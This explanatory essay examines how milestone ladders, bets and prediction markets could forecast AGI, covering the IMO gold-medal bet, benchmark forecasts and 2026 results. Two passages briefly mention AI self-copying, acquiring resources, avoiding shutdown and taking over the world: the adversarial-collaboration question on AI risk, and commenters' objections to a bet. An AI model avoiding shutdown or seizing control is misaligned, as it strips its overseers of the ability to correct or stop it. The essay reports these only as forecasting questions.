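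The post recommends at least three milestones, because with only two that are imperfectly correlated, traders can't tell which is closer to the hidden variable. Its author built a demonstration and offered up to $10,000 to help get the idea adopted, but later became less enthusiastic, doubting how valuable it is to collect such information. One reader admired the proposal but thought the extra effort of betting could put people off, since many ordinary forecasting questions already attract few forecasts. The author also knew of no neat way to let traders sell their bets, which would make early settlement matter even more than usual.

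### Composite scores

A different approach is to define AGI as the top of a scale, so that every rung is a lower score on the same test. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten areas, following a leading theory of human intelligence, and each area is worth up to 10 points. A total of 100% counts as AGI. Their results for two OpenAI models, from 2023 and 2025, were:

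| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Manifold's markets on the score list GPT-5's result as 58%, so a contract whose threshold is near a published score should name the version of the test it uses.

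The total rose by 30 points, while the score for storing long-term memories stayed at zero. A system could reach 90% while still scoring zero in that area. A contract on 90% would therefore be much less informative than one that also required at least five points in every area. Any score above 95% would meet this requirement, because a system with five points or fewer in any area can't exceed 95%.

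The test lists abilities to assess rather than fixed questions, so assessors can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder to train for than an ordinary benchmark, but it leaves more to the assessors' judgment. The definition leaves out physical skills and economic value. A system could score 100% and still be unable to build the model Ferrari that Metaculus requires, so anyone using the score to predict the Metaculus date has to estimate how the two are related.

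Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* prices the top of this scale. A system counts only if customers can use it, and if the test's authors or a credible third party announce its score within six months of release. If nobody bothers to test a qualifying system in time, it doesn't count. In December 2025, eleven traders had produced these prices:

| Released before the start of | Price |
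|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% |
| 2028 | 19% |
| 2029 | 30% |
| 2030 | 44% |
| 2032 | 60% |
| 2035 | 70% |

These prices imply a median in the second half of 2030. The market is still an outcome contract. A ladder would add contracts on lower scores, such as 70% before 2028.

A companion market, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, looks more like a ladder but prices only whether each event will come before AGI. In November 2025, seven traders gave a 64% chance that a model would score above 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, before AGI was released. They gave a 48% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% before then, and a 34% chance that AI-driven economic growth would exceed 6% a year for two quarters.

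An event that is very likely to precede AGI can still be a poor milestone if it is also likely to happen without AGI. Suppose AGI by 2032 has a 40% chance, and an event comes first in 90% of the futures where AGI arrives by then. If the event also happens in 85% of the futures where it doesn't, seeing the event raises the chance of AGI only to 41%. If the event happens in 30% of them, the chance rises to 67%. A market on the order of events doesn't measure how often the event happens without AGI. A designer would have to add a separate contract on the event, with its own deadline, and still estimate its false-alarm rate.

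## What milestones already reached have shown

AI systems have now reached enough milestones for us to check whether reaching them changed people's views of AGI as much as expected. Few people wrote down their expectations beforehand, so most of the evidence comes from two public bets and a few forecasting surveys.

### The Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal there by 2025.

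Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how AI progress would unfold, but most bets on that would have settled too late. Yudkowsky named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Their disagreement about the Olympiad was the clearest they could find that would resolve soon.

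In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

Unusually, Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other views. He would go from a 25% to perhaps a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For his estimates to be consistent, a failure should have lowered that chance to 23.7%. By the formula in the previous section, the contest settled about 1% of his uncertainty. He seems to have recognized this, since he described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about theorem proving, a field in which he had never worked.

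Christiano proposed scoring the two forecasts in bits. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did, because he gave that outcome 92%, only slightly more than Yudkowsky's 84%. He first suggested that if an AI won, observers should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. A commenter thought this far too strong, given how little time either man had spent on the question, and Christiano largely agreed.

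#### The result and the argument over it

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's model worked under the students' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*.

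About 2,900 people had traded on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, with a volume of 5 million mana. The market was based on a bet between two people and would resolve Yes if either bettor acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its price was 45% when one of them, Christiano, explained in 2025 how he would judge the result. He would count only fully correct solutions, and a company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems or report the best of a hundred attempts.

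The main ambiguity was the deadline. Christiano had meant an AI built before the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky had once spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". The later deadline would have let companies attempt the problems months after publication, and Christiano said he would have given that version a 10% chance. One trader in the Manifold market expected every model to have trained on the problems by December, and complained that the rules favored Yes because one man's word was enough to resolve it that way. The July results made the argument irrelevant. The price rose to 93%, and the market resolved Yes after Christiano confirmed the result.

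This market also had the usual problem of long waits. Soon after it opened, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and complained that the trade would lock up mana for years. Someone from Manifold replied and suggested several possible remedies, including a later-forecast contract on what the Olympiad market's price would be on 1 April 2022.

#### What each side took from it

Christiano had said that he would update less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. That happened, so his 40% was probably too high for this result. Neither man seems to have published a revised estimate for AGI because of the bet. After the bet ended, one commenter said they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

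Christiano first guessed that gold by 2025 was out of the question, then moved to 8% within a week after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs. Even before the contest, he thought he had made a common mistake, overestimating how hard tasks in his own field would be for a machine. But he also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics since his forecast had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

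The medal was a noisy measure of progress, because the same system could win gold one year and miss it the next, depending on the problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. A commenter on Christiano's post, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, had warned about this variation in 2022. In the 2015 contest, for example, the five easiest problems included two in geometry and two of other kinds that specialized software might solve by brute force.

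*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a separate bet on the same event, in which Michael Vassar asked his opponent how to turn winning such bets into "people actually updating". Christiano's advance statement is the best answer so far, but almost nobody else has made such a statement.

### Seven thresholds for people with short timelines

In April 2022, a forum post said there was more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded with a list of seven thresholds. They offered to bet that AI would reach no more than one of them, either by the start of 2026 at even odds or by the start of 2030 at 3:1 in their favor.

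Only two people took the offer. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on 2030. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. In a retrospective, Barnett was "quite shocked" at the reasoning behind almost every threshold:

| Threshold | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone earns 25%, and scores were already on course for 90% |
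| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations, or hardware worth $1 billion | The existing trend would get there in about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the Olympiad | Christiano had perhaps exaggerated the difficulty |
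| A robot that handles the dishes reliably at near-human speed | Probably still a sound bet |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by a self-driving Tesla | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

The rule for combining the thresholds further reduced Barnett and Besiroglu's chances of winning, because they would lose if AI reached any two of the seven. If each threshold had only a 25% chance of being reached, independently of the others, the chance of AI reaching at least two would still be 56%. Real thresholds are correlated, which lowers this figure somewhat, but the outcome always depended on the two easiest tests. By 2025, AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics tests but not the robot and driving tests.

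When a model did surprisingly well on MATH in 2022, Barnett cut his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%, but moved his median date for AGI by only a few years. He mainly concluded that he had misjudged the test. He had just looked through the dataset for the first time and decided that it was easy. He also noticed that the previous record, 6.9%, was set by a version of GPT-2, which was already an old model.

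This could be an excuse or a sound inference, and in Barnett's case it seems mostly sound. But it creates a problem for anyone who reads AGI odds from a ladder. Before the result, people say a milestone would raise their estimate a lot. Afterwards, they look at the test more closely, find it was easier than they had thought, and raise their estimate less than they said they would. A designer can reduce this effect by having forecasters work through a sample of the test before they give conditional estimates.

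After the concession, a commenter argued that Barnett should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect AGI between 2025 and 2029, but Barnett declined. Over two years, his median date for AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047, with his most likely date in the mid-2030s. He expected regulation, war or other setbacks to cause long delays, which a benchmark score could not rule out. In his December 2022 post, *Updating my AI timelines*, he also gave a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong about the whole subject.

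Barnett was right that losing the bet did not prove the other side's case. Suppose there is a 30% chance that timelines are short, and that AI passes two thresholds in 95% of futures with short timelines and in 70% of the others. Passing them raises the chance of short timelines only to 37%, while failing would have lowered it to 7%. The bet could have provided much stronger evidence against short timelines than for them.

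Commenters also objected that an AI might take over the world without being able to wash dishes, and that people who expect a takeover have little use for winnings in 2030. They also said the odds did not match the disputed claim, because someone who puts the danger at 30% need not give two thresholds a 75% chance of being met, which was the break-even point for taking the 2030 bet. This last objection is only partly fair, because the thresholds fell well short of AGI and anyone who took the danger seriously should have given them a chance well above 30%.

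### How forecasters did on benchmarks

The two bets involved only a few people, but larger groups have also forecast AI milestones. One example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament for superforecasters and subject experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group gave to the AI results that later occurred:

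| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecast for the Olympiad was almost the same as Christiano's, and Yudkowsky's 16% was nearly twice as high. But a single burst of progress in language models could explain all four related surprises, so they are not strong evidence against anyone's method. The institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and their views on long-run risk.

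By the end of 2024, forecasters had adjusted to faster progress. The group AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly early in their careers and recruited through its newsletter and social media. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
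| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

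The survey's benchmark forecasts were accurate, but they did not show who was right about AGI. Half of the respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that, taken naively, this accuracy suggests that such machines are on track for 2030. But respondents who expected them later did slightly better on the survey, though the difference could be due to chance.

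People can expect similar benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They differ largely over whether high benchmark scores mean AGI is close. A series of markets on benchmark scores would therefore pay both of them about equally, whoever was right about AGI.

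Revenue might separate the two camps better, because customers pay for useful work and not for test scores. The revenue forecast also missed by the widest factor of any in the table. But even the respondents, who were more optimistic about AI than most people, guessed only about half the true figure, so the result surprised both camps.

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest gathered new forecasts in January 2026 on topics including benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. They cannot score the forecasts until the year is over.

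#### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The panel's forecasts for 2026 were too low on at least one benchmark. For the best 2026 score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* gives a median forecast of 14%, when a system had already scored 33%.

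In spring 2026, panelists forecast the length of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

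The panel's long-run forecasts changed much less. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart on a scale of technological impact, where 8 is roughly comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. For 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. Allowing for the other 20% moves the median date to about 2057. Metaculus users, who could see the same benchmarks, expected their version of general AI in the early 2030s. The definitions differ, but at least some of the gap must come from different views on how near-term progress leads to AGI.

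### Two camps in search of a deciding question

If two sides disagree about what milestones mean, it may help to have them choose the milestones together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in spring 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The question did not cover when AGI will arrive.

One camp, made up of worried AI experts, put the risk at 20%, while the other, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two camps discussed each other's arguments at length and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. For each question, they estimated the risk if the answer was Yes and again if it was No, according to the institute's data notes in *adversarial-collab*. A milestone ladder needs the same inputs.

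One of the best questions in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. According to the paper, the answer would close the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point on average. The discussion itself also changed people's views little. In an article on the study, Matthews observes that so much exposure to opposing arguments should have changed them more if the dispute were mainly about missing information.

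One point out of 20 is a small shift for the best question that two motivated groups could find, but it is an average, and a Yes would move people further. The figure also doesn't apply directly to arrival dates, since two people may both expect AGI in 2032 and disagree completely about whether it will be dangerous. A gap about dates could be easier to close, because each year without AGI counts against early forecasts, whereas a safe year is little evidence about a catastrophe that might come in 2090, but nobody has run a comparable study on AGI dates.

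### Milestones passed while the AGI questions stayed open

During 2026, AI systems passed several milestones that designers might have put near the top of a ladder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 85% in April on ARC-AGI-2, the abstract visual puzzles used earlier as an example of a first rung, according to TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2*. In the fall, Metaculus forecasters expected a best score of 96.5% before 2027, with the middle half of the forecast between 94.4% and 98.3%. That forecast implied a chance of a little over 40% that a system would reach the example rung, a score above 97%. By then, the result would have depended mostly on a point or two near the top of the scale, which has little to do with AGI.

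Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts the AI into unfamiliar games without instructions. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* that every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Whether a contract on a score of 80% paid out would have depended on which software its terms specified.

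ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, had expected AI to need more moves than people even after it could finish the games. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize still does not call it AGI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and clear goals, and that ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. ARC Prize does think a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, so it considers failing the test more informative than passing it.

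AI progress in mathematics was even faster. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved No, but by September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Someone who lowered their AGI estimate because of the No would have seen contrary evidence less than nine months later.

In the same month, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Astra then formalized and checked the proof. A year earlier, 277 experts on the institute's panel had forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems (LEAP's *Wave 2*, 2025). The median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Spread evenly over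 the years, that would be only about 4% for the first twelve months.

After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said outright that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a test or definition. It adds that the system behind the Navier–Stokes proof was not Astra, and that feats by several systems do not show what any one of them can do. Between June and the fall, Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier by more than two years, but both AGI questions remained open.

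### Poor proxies or odd hurdles

Two things could explain why AI passed so many milestones without settling the AGI questions. The milestones may be poor proxies that systems can reach while still lacking much of what people mean by AGI. Or the AGI questions may include odd requirements that delay a Yes even if a system is already as capable as the question writers had in mind.

The weakly general AI question offers the best evidence that odd hurdles can delay settlement. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of its four tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). By his count, GPT-4.5 had passed a simple Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. But these are three different models, and the question requires a single system to pass all four tests. A trader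 in Manifold's market on weak AGI bet on No because of the game and the single-system requirement.

Montezuma's Revenge itself may not be a great obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes of play, and its median forecast in 2025 was January 2026. Only 61 people contributed, but their forecast suggests that they did not see the more generous limit of 100 hours as a serious barrier. However, AI companies have little commercial reason to train a leading language model on a game from the 1980s.

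Turing tests have a similar problem. A trader in Manifold's *AGI When* sold their whole position after deciding that the market was flawed. Somebody has to stage the test, and the model has to pretend to be human, which companies train their models not to do. The trader thought these requirements could delay a result by years, whatever AI was capable of.

Such delays can make a price misleading. Suppose there is a 95% chance that some system could pass all four tests by the end of 2027, but only a 60% chance that somebody runs them all on one system and publishes the results. The contract is then worth $0.57, and a reader could mistake a lack of interest in testing AI on old video games for doubt about what AI can do. The market's operator could mostly fix this by offering to pay for the tests.

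Assembling the model Ferrari in the harder Metaculus question is a more substantial hurdle. Robots lag behind software, as they did in Barnett and Besiroglu's list. The requirement is odd in a test of cognitive work, but reasonable for someone who wants to know when AI could take over most jobs. Either way, a set of milestones meant to predict the Metaculus date needs one on robotics, because forecasts based only on mathematics and coding tests will probably be too early.

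Odd hurdles can't explain everything, though. The expert panel's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. It doesn't require robots, games or a Turing test, yet the median expert still expected AGI around 2050. That forecast may be too late, as the experts' forecasts were on several benchmarks, and they made it before Astra and the Navier–Stokes proof. But it suggests that many informed people think the milestones leave out a large part of AGI. For this definition, the better explanation is that the milestones are poor proxies for AGI, though the odd hurdles probably matter more for the weakly general question.

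When a question resolves also depends on how its test combines the parts. Barnett and Besiroglu's bet needed only two of seven thresholds, so the easiest ones decided it. The Metaculus questions need every part, so they can't resolve positively until the slowest one is met. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage chose a rule in between, under which a system must complete at least eight of ten very different tasks. That way, a few easy tasks aren't enough, and failing one or two odd ones doesn't block the result.
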